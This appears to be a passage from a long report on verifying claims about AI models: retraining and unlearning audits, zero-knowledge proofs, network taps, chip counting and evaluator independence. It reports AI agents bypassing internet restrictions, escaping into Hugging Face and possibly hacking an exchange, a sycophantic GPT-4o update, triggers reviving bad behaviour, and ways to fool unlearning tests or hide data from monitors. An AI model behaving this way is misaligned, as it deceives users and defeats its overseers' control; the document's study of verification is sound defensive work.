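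After the full repair, the model gave almost no bad answers. But when the researchers told it to write its answer in the format of a computer program, which resembled the original bad training, bad answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same instruction.

A rate as low as 0.41% is easy to miss. Even a tester who thought of adding the instruction would have a 44% chance of finding no bad answers in a sample of 200.

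The difference was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. In one experiment, a fifth of the examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a bad answer to someone who was bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the person was on a fishing trip.

These experiments are small and artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and they don't show how often commercial retraining fails in this way. The repair also greatly reduced the bad behaviour. But the company in the example could easily have trained version 2 on short, direct questions about medicines, and the old advice might then return when a patient pastes in a table of prescriptions.

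Training on good examples can make behaviour worse. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), such training increased bad behaviour in all four models on tests about the same subject as the examples. One small Llama model trained on well-behaved examples about privacy misbehaved in 31.2% of the privacy tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody is measuring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

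The update combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead, although none of the tests it used to decide on the launch specifically measured sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

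OpenAI wrote this account within days of the event. Its most important admission is that the company launched the update despite its testers' doubts, and a company has no obvious reason to invent that.

A perfect log of these events would have listed four states: the old version, the update, the update with a new system prompt, and the old version again. Even with accurate entries and honest witnesses, readers would have learned nothing about flattery from it. The log would still have been useful, because OpenAI had not actively announced the update and admits that its release notes gave too little information. Outsiders who knew the date of the update could have compared the model's answers from before and after it.

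The rollback is the easiest part to verify, since matching manifests would mean that the old behaviour was back too.

Models often seem to learn unintended lessons from training. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The researchers found similar failures in models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In an open model whose training data they could inspect, they traced many failures to accidental patterns in the data, such as a style of question that nearly always came with the same kind of answer.

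Testers can search for differences that nobody has predicted. The method of Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, works as follows:

1. Both versions answer the same questions, which the testers have grouped by subject.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference, such as "the new version agrees with the user more often".
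3. Another language model receives new answers without knowing which version wrote them, and uses the description to score which version each one resembles.
4. A statistical test, corrected for the number of descriptions, keeps only those that reliably separate the two versions.

The researchers tested the method by secretly giving a model one of 36 personalities. The method identified the personality in every run, and on average in 65% of the groups of questions about other subjects. The hospital could use it on answers saved in February, but questions about medicines might not have exposed a model that encourages anger.

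### Committing before the test

Once the hospital has decided which behaviour to measure, the company might tailor version 2 to the test. *Commit-then-challenge* prevents this by having the company fix the model before anyone chooses the questions. *zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, does this without revealing the weights:

1. The auditor chooses a measure and the range of scores she will accept.
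2. The company sends her a commitment to the weights of version 2.
3. She picks the test texts and sends them to the company.
4. The company runs version 2 on the texts and reports the score.
5. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights give this score on these texts.
6. She checks the proof, and whether the score is in the accepted range.

If the company saw the texts before step 2, it could train version 2 to do well on exactly those texts. After step 2, any changed weights would not match the commitment. The auditor needs new texts for the next version because the company has now seen these.

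The standard measure is the *loss*, which is lower the more probable the model considers a given text. For tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

loss = −ln p₁ − ln p₂ − …

Suppose the auditor's text is a question about two medicines followed by a safe answer, and only two tokens of the answer count toward the loss. Version 2 gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, so its loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. Version 1 gives them 0.1 and 0.25, so its loss is 3.69.

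The company can also prove that version 2 improves on an earlier committed version. If the commitment to version 1 has been in the witnessed log since January, the company can't substitute a worse model to make the improvement look larger.

On one AI chip, producing a proof for a text of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor needed less than half a second to check a proof. Committing to the weights took 138 to 206 seconds more for the smaller models, but the company has to do this only once per version. For the 13-billion-weight model, proving the scores on 1,000 texts one after another would take about 36 hours, which is practical for a version that stays in service for months.

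These times cover only the model's main operations, which the researchers timed separately on made-up data of the right dimensions and then added up. For the 13-billion-weight model, they estimated part of the time from other measurements. A complete test of a real model could therefore take longer. Like most such proofs, this one applies to a whole-number copy of the weights.

Checking every training step takes a great deal of computing and can still miss manipulation. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that a company can bias a model by choosing the random numbers that start its training, even if it then carries out every step correctly. Their method instead proves that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one. It doesn't work for training language models, because it requires a *convex* problem,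 in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best overall.

A model with a good loss can still behave unsafely, because it can assign the safe answer a high probability and write a dangerous one in the remaining cases. zkLLMPoT allows other measures, including scores for refusals or toxic language, but each has to be a fixed calculation. The paper warns against reading a proof as a broader guarantee of a model's safety. The auditor's texts also have to include unusual formats, or a model like the one Dubiński and colleagues repaired could pass.

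### Claims that a model has forgotten something

Some claims are about what was removed from a model. Suppose a patient learns that the company trained version 2 on her medical records and asks it to remove them. Deleting the records from the company's disks doesn't remove their effect on the weights. *Machine unlearning* is an attempt to remove that effect. In exact unlearning, the company retrains the model from scratch without the records. In approximate unlearning, it uses much less computation by adjusting the existing weights to imitate the result of retraining.

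An expert can't settle whether the patient's records contributed to a model by examining its final weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A training step uses the average gradient of a batch. Suppose her record has a gradient of 1 for some weight and the other example in the batch has a gradient of 3, for an average of 2. Two different examples with gradients of 0 and 4 have the same average, so with a learning rate of 0.01 either batch moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.48.

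If the company can find such substitutes for every batch that contained her record, it can present a training history that omits the record without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an outsider can audit only the procedure the company followed, not the weights alone.

Real models have billions of weights, and a substitute batch would have to match the original on all of them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites research that found exact forgery unrealistic because small rounding errors grow during training. It also proves, under an assumption about the data, that a randomly chosen example will almost never work as a forgery unless somebody has engineered it. An auditor who replays steps and requires exact matches is therefore much harder to fool than one who accepts small discrepancies. Exact duplicates remain a problem because replacing a record with its duplicate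 does not change the calculation.

Cryptographers have designed proofs that the procedure was followed. Balan and colleagues describe a system with three proofs, which cover the original training, the unlearning, and the record's absence from the dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, point out that even a company that proves every calculation can cheat by choosing batches whose effect imitates that of the deleted record. Their system selects the batches using publicly checkable random numbers. Another proof flags remaining examples that affect the model in nearly the same way as the deleted one, though someone still has to decide what to do about them.

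This system relies on complete retraining, which is rarely affordable for a large language model. *ZK-APEX* (2025) instead proves that the operator ran an agreed unlearning procedure on committed weights. It does not cover deletion of the old weights. No proof about the new weights can show that every copy of the old ones is gone, so the patient would still have to trust that the company had deleted them.

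For approximate unlearning, the available evidence is mostly statistical. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven methods on whether they removed the requested data, preserved other abilities, hid from outsiders which data had gone, and gave the operator evidence of the deletion. No method did well on all four. The evidence is a comparison between the old and new models, averaged over the words of a text:

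gap = average of (ln p_old − ln p_new)

The gap should be large for deleted texts and close to zero for the rest. Where the gap for deleted texts was too small, the researchers trained the model directly to widen it to 6. At that gap, the new model assigns each word a probability about 400 times lower, on average, than the old model did.

The operator computes this figure itself, and a model trained to produce a large gap will produce one whether or not the knowledge is gone. In the system the researchers propose for actual use, the original model drafts the answers, and the system rejects any draft with too large a gap. A patient who had asked the company to delete her data would probably not expect the old model to still be running.

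Tests of outputs can also be fooled. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, fooled such tests of image classifiers about 97% of the time without changing how the models represent images internally. Comparing the internal representations of both versions of a model gave the right verdict in 94.9% to 98.9% of cases.

An auditor with a copy of the weights can test a claim that a model has lost dangerous knowledge by trying to bring the knowledge back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. It also cites the conclusion that current unlearning methods mainly obscure knowledge. *Less is More* (2026) reports that its own method also allowed a partial recovery.

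*DETER* (2026) measures how much training text a model needs before it performs as well in the target subject as a model with nothing removed. Models whose developers had suppressed the subject during pre-training needed substantially more than models that had unlearned it later. This is a reason for some scepticism when a company says it has removed knowledge from a finished model in a quick update. The auditor can at least report how much training it took to recover the knowledge, which is more informative than saying the model has forgotten it.

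### Claims that rest on human judgment

It often takes a physician to judge whether an answer about medicines is dangerous. Suppose the company announces that physicians rated 95% of version 2's answers to real patients as safe. It can't publish the conversations, so it would like to prove the figure in zero knowledge. But the proof can't repeat the physicians' judgments, because they aren't calculations.

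Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can handle every claim of this kind, even if the checker is willing to take a very long time. In one of their examples, a drug company claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test, but wants to keep its structure secret. Their argument simplifies this case to a huge table of random results, with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. A 0 means that the molecule passed, and the company claims to know a row that contains only zeros.

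A cheat could pick any row, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise do what an honest company would do. The buyer would receive the same messages as from an honest company whose row really contained only zeros. She can tell the difference only by sending that row's molecule to the laboratory herself, which requires knowing its structure. So any method that reliably catches the cheat also reveals an honest company's secret.

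Adding a second AI system to argue against the claim doesn't help. A system with access to the secret may reveal it, and one without access is in the same position as the buyer.

The theorem rules out a general method of proof, but some individual claims may still be provable, and physicians' ratings are more predictable than the random results in the table. A company would still need a special argument for why its own claim was an exception.

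The difficulty disappears if the laboratory or the physician signs each answer together with the question. The company can then prove, without revealing the conversations, that it holds a set of validly signed ratings and that 95% of them are "safe", because checking signatures and counting ratings are ordinary calculations. The physicians still see the conversations, and the hospital has to trust them to sign only their real judgments and to keep their signing keys secret.

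For a changed model, each signed rating should also include the commitment to version 2, or the company could reuse ratings of another version. A physician can't tell which version wrote an answer, so the company would have to prove separately that version 2 wrote it. The auditor should choose the physicians and the conversations after the company has committed to the weights. Otherwise the company could collect ratings from 50 physicians and use only the most favourable ones.

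The company could do without signatures by having a committed AI model do the rating, because the model's verdict is a calculation that a proof can cover. The hospital would then need evidence that the model's verdicts agree with physicians', and that evidence again depends on human judgment.

Signatures also can't correct for asking users the wrong question. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o came from real users. If every user had signed their ratings, OpenAI could have proved that people liked the answers, but the answers would have been just as sycophantic.

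## Showing that nothing was left out of the record

Even if the company has supplied good evidence about version 2 on every point so far, version 1 may still be running on another server and answering patients of a different hospital. That would not make any of the evidence false, because all of it is about version 2.

A record is *complete* if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. The company can show that a version exists by producing it, but to show that no other version exists, it would have to open every place where one could be running to inspection. Tree heads can expose a truncated log, but neither they nor inclusion proofs can reveal an event that the company never logged.

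Tax inspectors have a similar problem with a shop that sells some of its goods without receipts. The receipts it does issue may all be genuine, so the inspector counts the goods that came in and the goods still on the shelves, and asks where the rest went. The proposals for AI similarly measure something the operator can't avoid using, such as network cables or chips, and require the operator to account for the whole amount.

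### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Completeness matters most when a company says it has stopped doing something, because it is then claiming only that something did not happen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains its models from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI used the time to find the cause and add further blocks.

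Press reports leave it unclear exactly what OpenAI stopped, and when. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report, which says the company stopped the affected training run and "subsequently decided to pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.) The full pause therefore began some time after the first run stopped, and may not have covered the whole period from 20 September. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee wrote that "all inference" for these models had stopped. This claim is broader, since it would also rule out answering questions without tools. Neither statement names the models. A witness would need to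 settle these points before signing a statement about the pause.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 28 September that it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders had very little to check. They could see that the model hadn't come out, but a company can delay a release and continue training. As a separate reason for the delay, OpenAI said the model hadn't quite met its safety standard.

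Agents sometimes leave traces on other people's computers. The research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Similar traces from 27 September would have cast serious doubt on the pause. But a training run that stays within its restrictions leaves no such traces, so the better OpenAI contains its models, the less outsiders can learn this way. An electricity meter wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI kept to the pause either, because the pause still allowed it to use its chips for less capable models.

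People inside OpenAI were better placed to know. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal safety group may review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but neither group is independent of the operator.

None of this suggests that OpenAI broke the pause, but it did have a reason to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made the decision without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards. Its rival Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training new models by six weeks. Neither company could confirm what the other had done.

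### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, about six weeks after the pause ended, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its safety work from within the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code and training data among the things they may see where an evaluation needs them. One of the four, METR, is to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

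This is much more than outsiders had in September, but it isn't designed to show that nothing else is running. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, another of the four, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who knew of an undeclared training run might reasonably keep quiet.

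By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Whoever is right, even a perfect examination of one training run can't show that no other run took place.

Wider access would instead leave outsiders with more material than they could review themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and that one of the researchers said these agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong. Outsiders searching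 for an omission that may not exist need a method that doesn't depend on reading everything.

### Recording everything that crosses a boundary

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out such a method. Its author, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed it for two rival states that have agreed on limits to AI. The operator is a state together with all its companies, and may be trying to cheat. The *verifier*, the other state, may be trying to steal the operator's secrets. The system works as follows:

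1. Inspectors draw a boundary around a group of AI servers and make sure that data can cross it only through certain cables.
2. A simple device on each cable, called a *network tap*, copies all the traffic and hashes it piece by piece. It has no software for an attacker to alter.
3. The verifier receives the hashes and nothing else. The operator keeps the traffic itself and lists which hashes belong to which job.
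4. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The operator takes the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
6. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, repeat the declared calculation, and check that the rules allowed it.
7. A short verdict leaves the room, and the data stay there.

Suppose the operator trains a secret model and leaves the job off its list. The training data still had to enter through a tapped cable, so the verifier holds their hashes. If the verifier picks one of those hashes, the operator must produce data that match it and explain them as permitted work. If the operator doesn't produce the data, it fails the test. The operator can't leave traffic out of the record, because the taps hash all of it, whatever it contains.

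The verifier can also recheck old records later with better software. If the operator has to keep the data for long enough, anyone who cheats must therefore evade detection methods that nobody has invented yet.

Random checks can limit cheating but can't rule it out. Cankaya would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become efficient enough, and estimates what they could achieve for an operator whose 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day. With another 100 chips for proofs, the operator could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a 13-billion-weight model. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules, but that could still be nearly 4.8 million requests a day.

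### Training that stays inside the boundary

The method suits a service that answers questions, because every question and answer crosses the boundary. It is harder to apply to a pause in training. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, but little of it has to leave the group. A group of a few hundred chips can answer questions, but for training, inspectors would have to put the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster links between chips, where they could probably record only random samples.

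The verifier can also compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. If a group of chips can generate a million tokens a second and the declared answers account for 600,000, the operator has to explain the other 40%. It might say the chips were idle, as many are at night.

The verifier can check that idle chips aren't holding a model by filling their memory with random data, which the operator can't compress, and then asking for randomly chosen parts of it. If the answers are right and come quickly enough, the memory has no room for a model. Cankaya estimates that filling a group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks several hours.

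The timing matters because the operator could keep the random data on another machine and fetch each answer from there. Reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can distinguish the two. Inspectors could avoid the problem by disconnecting the chips from other machines during the test.

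For OpenAI's pause, filling the memory would have worked only on otherwise idle chips. On chips in use, inspectors would have had to check that the work wasn't training, evaluation or tool use by one of the most capable models.

### Each side checks the other's machines

Neither state would trust a chip the other had made. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without changing its visible layout. For three decades, nuclear arms control researchers tried to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple chips.

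Cankaya proposes that each side watch the other's machines from outside. The verifier supplies the taps, and the operator worries that they might send out secrets along with the hashes, so a glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the taps send. The operator can then compute the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the taps sent nothing else.

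A tap could still hide a message in the timing or the colour of its light. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and sends it on at a different time. The operator could then alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device for comparison.

The sealed room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same data, and no verdict leaves the room unless their results agree. The verifier's most security-critical machine can be very simple, because it can give the heavy calculations to a fast, untrusted chip. It sends that chip the inputs without the operator's claimed result. If the chip returns the same result, it almost certainly did the calculation.

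Both sides only need to inspect parts with no computing power, such as the splitters, which are essentially two glass fibres fused together. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope or take it to a laboratory. They still need guards, cameras and inspections to make sure nobody swaps the equipment or lays another cable.

A cheat might also send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below about a kilobit a second, since stopping them completely would be far harder. At that rate, smuggling out 810 gigabytes of weights would take about 205 years. The limit is much less effective against secret use of a trained model, because the same leak could carry about 125 characters of text a second, which is enough for conversations with a model inside.

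### Deterring a cheat who must stay hidden

The design doesn't need to catch every violation. A state that openly breaks an agreement can attack the equipment as often as it likes, but one that wants to seem honest has to avoid detection every time. Cankaya takes the condition for deterring such a cheat from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost of being caught and G is the expected gain.

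Suppose a secret training run would be worth $1 billion to a state, and getting caught would cost it $20 billion in lost trade. To deter the state, the chance of detection has to be more than 5%. If the run makes 0.1% of the records false, the sampling formula for training steps gives a chance just above 5% with 52 random checks. Deterrence therefore takes far fewer checks than the about 3,000 needed for a 95% chance of detection.

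Now suppose the run would give the state a decisive military lead, which it values at $10 trillion. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would lose only $20 billion, so no number of checks would deter it. The other states would have to threaten it with a loss it values at more than $10 trillion, and they might not be able to carry out that threat once it had its military lead.

This calculation assumes that the cheat keeps the gain after being caught. If the verifier catches it early enough to stop the run, cheating doesn't pay as long as

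p × C > (1 − p) × G

With a gain of $10 trillion, the chance of early detection then has to be above 99.8%. That is very demanding, but possible in principle. So when the gain is decisive, the speed of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. A sample the verifier opens a year later is of little use if the secret run takes three months.

Deterrence also depends on how likely a state thinks it is to be caught cheating. A state could build a copy of the monitoring equipment, practise on it in secret, and use only an attack that had worked every time. It would then believe its chance of being caught was close to zero. That belief might be wrong, because the real system has guards and several independent checks, but the state still wouldn't be deterred.

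### Telling a fault from a violation

A failed check doesn't prove that anyone cheated. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory, or the checking software can misjudge an unusual case. Suppose an honest data centre fails one check in 10,000 for these reasons. At 3,000 checks a day, it would fail about 110 a year. A verifier that treats every failure as a violation will soon wreck the agreement, but if it accepts every excuse, a cheat can blame its own failures on faulty equipment.

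The excuse weakens the deterrent. Suppose cheating would gain $3 billion, the penalty is $20 billion and a cheater has a 95% chance of failing the check. The expected penalty is $19 billion, far more than the gain. If only one failure in ten leads to a penalty, the expected penalty drops to $1.9 billion and cheating becomes worthwhile, even though the equipment works as well as before.

Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like. The two sides would also agree on a procedure in which the operator gradually reveals more information until both can tell whether error or malice caused the failure. Cankaya doesn't specify the steps and calls this partly a political question. The operator will be reluctant to reveal much, particularly because the verifier could cause faults on purpose. Whether a fault occurs can also carry one bit of secret information,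 so the two sides would need to set a limit on faults.

Several practical questions are also open. Much of the traffic at an AI data centre has nothing to do with answering questions or training models, and nobody knows how much of it an operator could reproduce on demand. The two sides would have to find a secure way to install and power the equipment, and a way to raise an alarm that the operator can't block. They would also have to decide how much secret computing would matter.

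### Dividing the chips into compartments

Inspectors might be able to rule out a large training run without reading any data. They would divide the chips into small compartments, limit the speed of the links between compartments and check the cables. In ordinary training on many chips, the chips must share their updates at every step. For a model with 405 billion weights, one full set of updates is about 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a link limited to one gigabit a second takes 1.8 hours, so 100,000 steps would take about 20 years.

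This would protect the operator's secrets better than the sealed room, because inspectors would learn only how the chips are connected. But engineers can compress the updates and share them less often. If they cut the traffic by a factor of 500, the same link could carry the updates for the whole run in about 15 days. Inspectors would have to set the limit with future training methods in mind, and a very low limit might interfere with permitted work.

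The method also doesn't rule out work small enough to fit into one compartment. The company in the example could have fine-tuned version 1 on a few chips. OpenAI's pause covered training, evaluation and tool use, and the last two can run in a compartment far too small to train a large model. Compartments are therefore better suited to an agreement that bans only very large training runs.

### Counting the chips

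Taps and compartments cover only the data centres that inspectors know about. A state could follow every rule at those sites and train a secret model somewhere else. To rule this out, inspectors have to account for the chips.

Yonadav Shavit made an early proposal of this kind in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would check the fingerprints from a random sample of chips against the developer's account of its training. Authorities would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could secretly gather a large stock. Cankaya keeps the random sampling but moves the recording into separate devices, because a rival state would not trust records made by the chips themselves.

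Suppose a state has bought a million chips, and 30,000 of them are training a secret model. If all the chips are in declared data centres, inspecting 100 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 30,000. If the state has moved the 30,000 to an undeclared building, inspecting chips in the declared centres will never find any of them, however many the inspectors sample. The inspectors can discover the problem only by counting the chips in the declared centres, finding 970,000, and asking about the rest.

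The state might claim that the missing chips had broken. Inspectors could require it to hand in broken chips, but they would still need to know reliably how many it had bought. That figure has to come from the manufacturers, which are few enough to watch. It won't include smuggled chips or those sold before the counting began, so starting late leaves an unknown number of chips uncounted.

### Whether this could be built in time

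*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School, concluded that states could verify many kinds of agreement on AI without speculative advances in technology, even if they barely trusted each other. Cankaya is similarly hopeful about the equipment, because stock exchanges, telephone companies and armed forces already tap their networks. The Frankfurt exchange used 60 devices to do this. Cankaya therefore wants a system that states can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware and ideally less than 1%.

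These are targets, and nobody has built and tested the whole system. The taps also need a filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic. The most advanced filter Cankaya found was a reprogrammed commercial switch. An agreement between states would probably need a version built into fixed circuits, which doesn't exist yet. The cost estimate for the taps depends on total traffic being at most about 100 times the traffic from users' requests, and nobody has confirmed this at a real data centre. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and published it partly to find out what is wrong with it.

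In the nuclear case, researchers spent decades trying to build electronics that rival states could trust and largely failed, which is a reason to doubt any short timetable. But Cankaya's design avoids that problem, since each side needs to trust only its own machines and some pieces of glass. It seems plausible that engineers could build a prototype fairly quickly if governments paid for it. Installing the system in every large data centre and agreeing on what to do about failed checks would probably take much longer.

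The demand may come sooner. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their systems exceed human abilities. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits, and that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI published on its preferred measure of progress.

A pause at a single company is easier to verify than an agreement between rival states, because a regulator can usually trust chips from an established manufacturer, enter the building and question staff under oath. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now has a central system, Control Room, that manages its research computing and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. If that system logged every job and OpenAI published a daily commitment to the log, an inspector could later compare the jobs logged during a pause with the capacity of the company's chips.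 The inspector would need to get the list of chips from someone else, such as the cloud companies that rent them out, because Control Room can't log jobs on chips that OpenAI never connected to it.

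## Who may act as a witness, and what the law requires

An inspector who wants to compare OpenAI's job logs with an outside list of its chips needs permission to enter. If OpenAI gives that permission, it can also decide which logs she sees and whether anyone reads her findings. The earlier calculation of how many signatures to require began with a guess at how many witnesses are dishonest, and cryptography can't supply that number. The hospital can get some idea of it by asking four questions about each witness:

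1. Who pays it?
2. Who chooses what it sees?
3. May it publish what it finds?
4. What happens if it refuses to sign?

Suppose the company in the example hires an auditor to confirm that version 2 went into service on 1 March. The company pays her, picks the files she reads and approves her report before anyone else sees it. If she refuses to sign, it hires someone else. The auditor may be honest, but the hospital can learn almost nothing from her signature, because the company would have got a signature whether the entry was true or false.

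Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that outsiders who assess the company shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. This addresses the first question but does little to address the other three. The best model for the fourth is the witness protocol for logs. Under that protocol, the hospital's software rejects a tree head that lacks a required signature, whereas an operator can usually ignore a human witness's refusal.

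### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that as of July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, which means acting on aims their developers didn't intend. The report includes a review of this argument by Claude, which is not independent because it is Anthropic's own model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an outside opinion in October.

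Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

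METR is fairly independent financially. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it is funded by donations and accepts no fees for its assessments. But AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR could hardly study unreleased models without the companies' consent, so it depends on them operationally to some degree.

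In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

Despite these ties, METR's record doesn't look like that of a captured reviewer. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that models would automate research. METR found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had since appeared.

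The October review does badly on the second question. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and inspected nothing itself. That version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version were therefore likely to get too favourable an impression. METR had a similar problem, since it couldn't know what Anthropic had left out of the internal version.

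Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR says that Anthropic's feedback led to small changes but altered none of the conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but the same arrangement would let a company hide unfavorable ones. If a company commissioned five reviews and vetoed the two most critical, the reviewers who wrote the other three could each truthfully say that the company removed nothing, and the public would never hear of the two it vetoed.

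A refusal by METR would have had no formal effect, because Anthropic had published its report two months earlier and no release depended on METR's agreement. The harsh review in May had some influence, because METR published a second version alongside it to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Embarrassment can influence a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but it is a weak sanction against one that doesn't.

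METR judged an argument about risk rather than witnessing a change. Nobody there signed a statement that one model, identified by its hash, had replaced another. A relying party who wants that statement would have to ask for it separately.

### Evaluators inside the company

The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving METR access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question the redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

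Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Without the architecture, METR can't replay a training step. It could still watch an engineer hash the files of a new version and sign the result, which would stop the company from substituting other files later.

Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval first. A hospital that reads "reviewed by outside experts" should therefore find out what terms those experts accepted.

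In a separate assessment, METR studied internal data for about eleven weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe this finding. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

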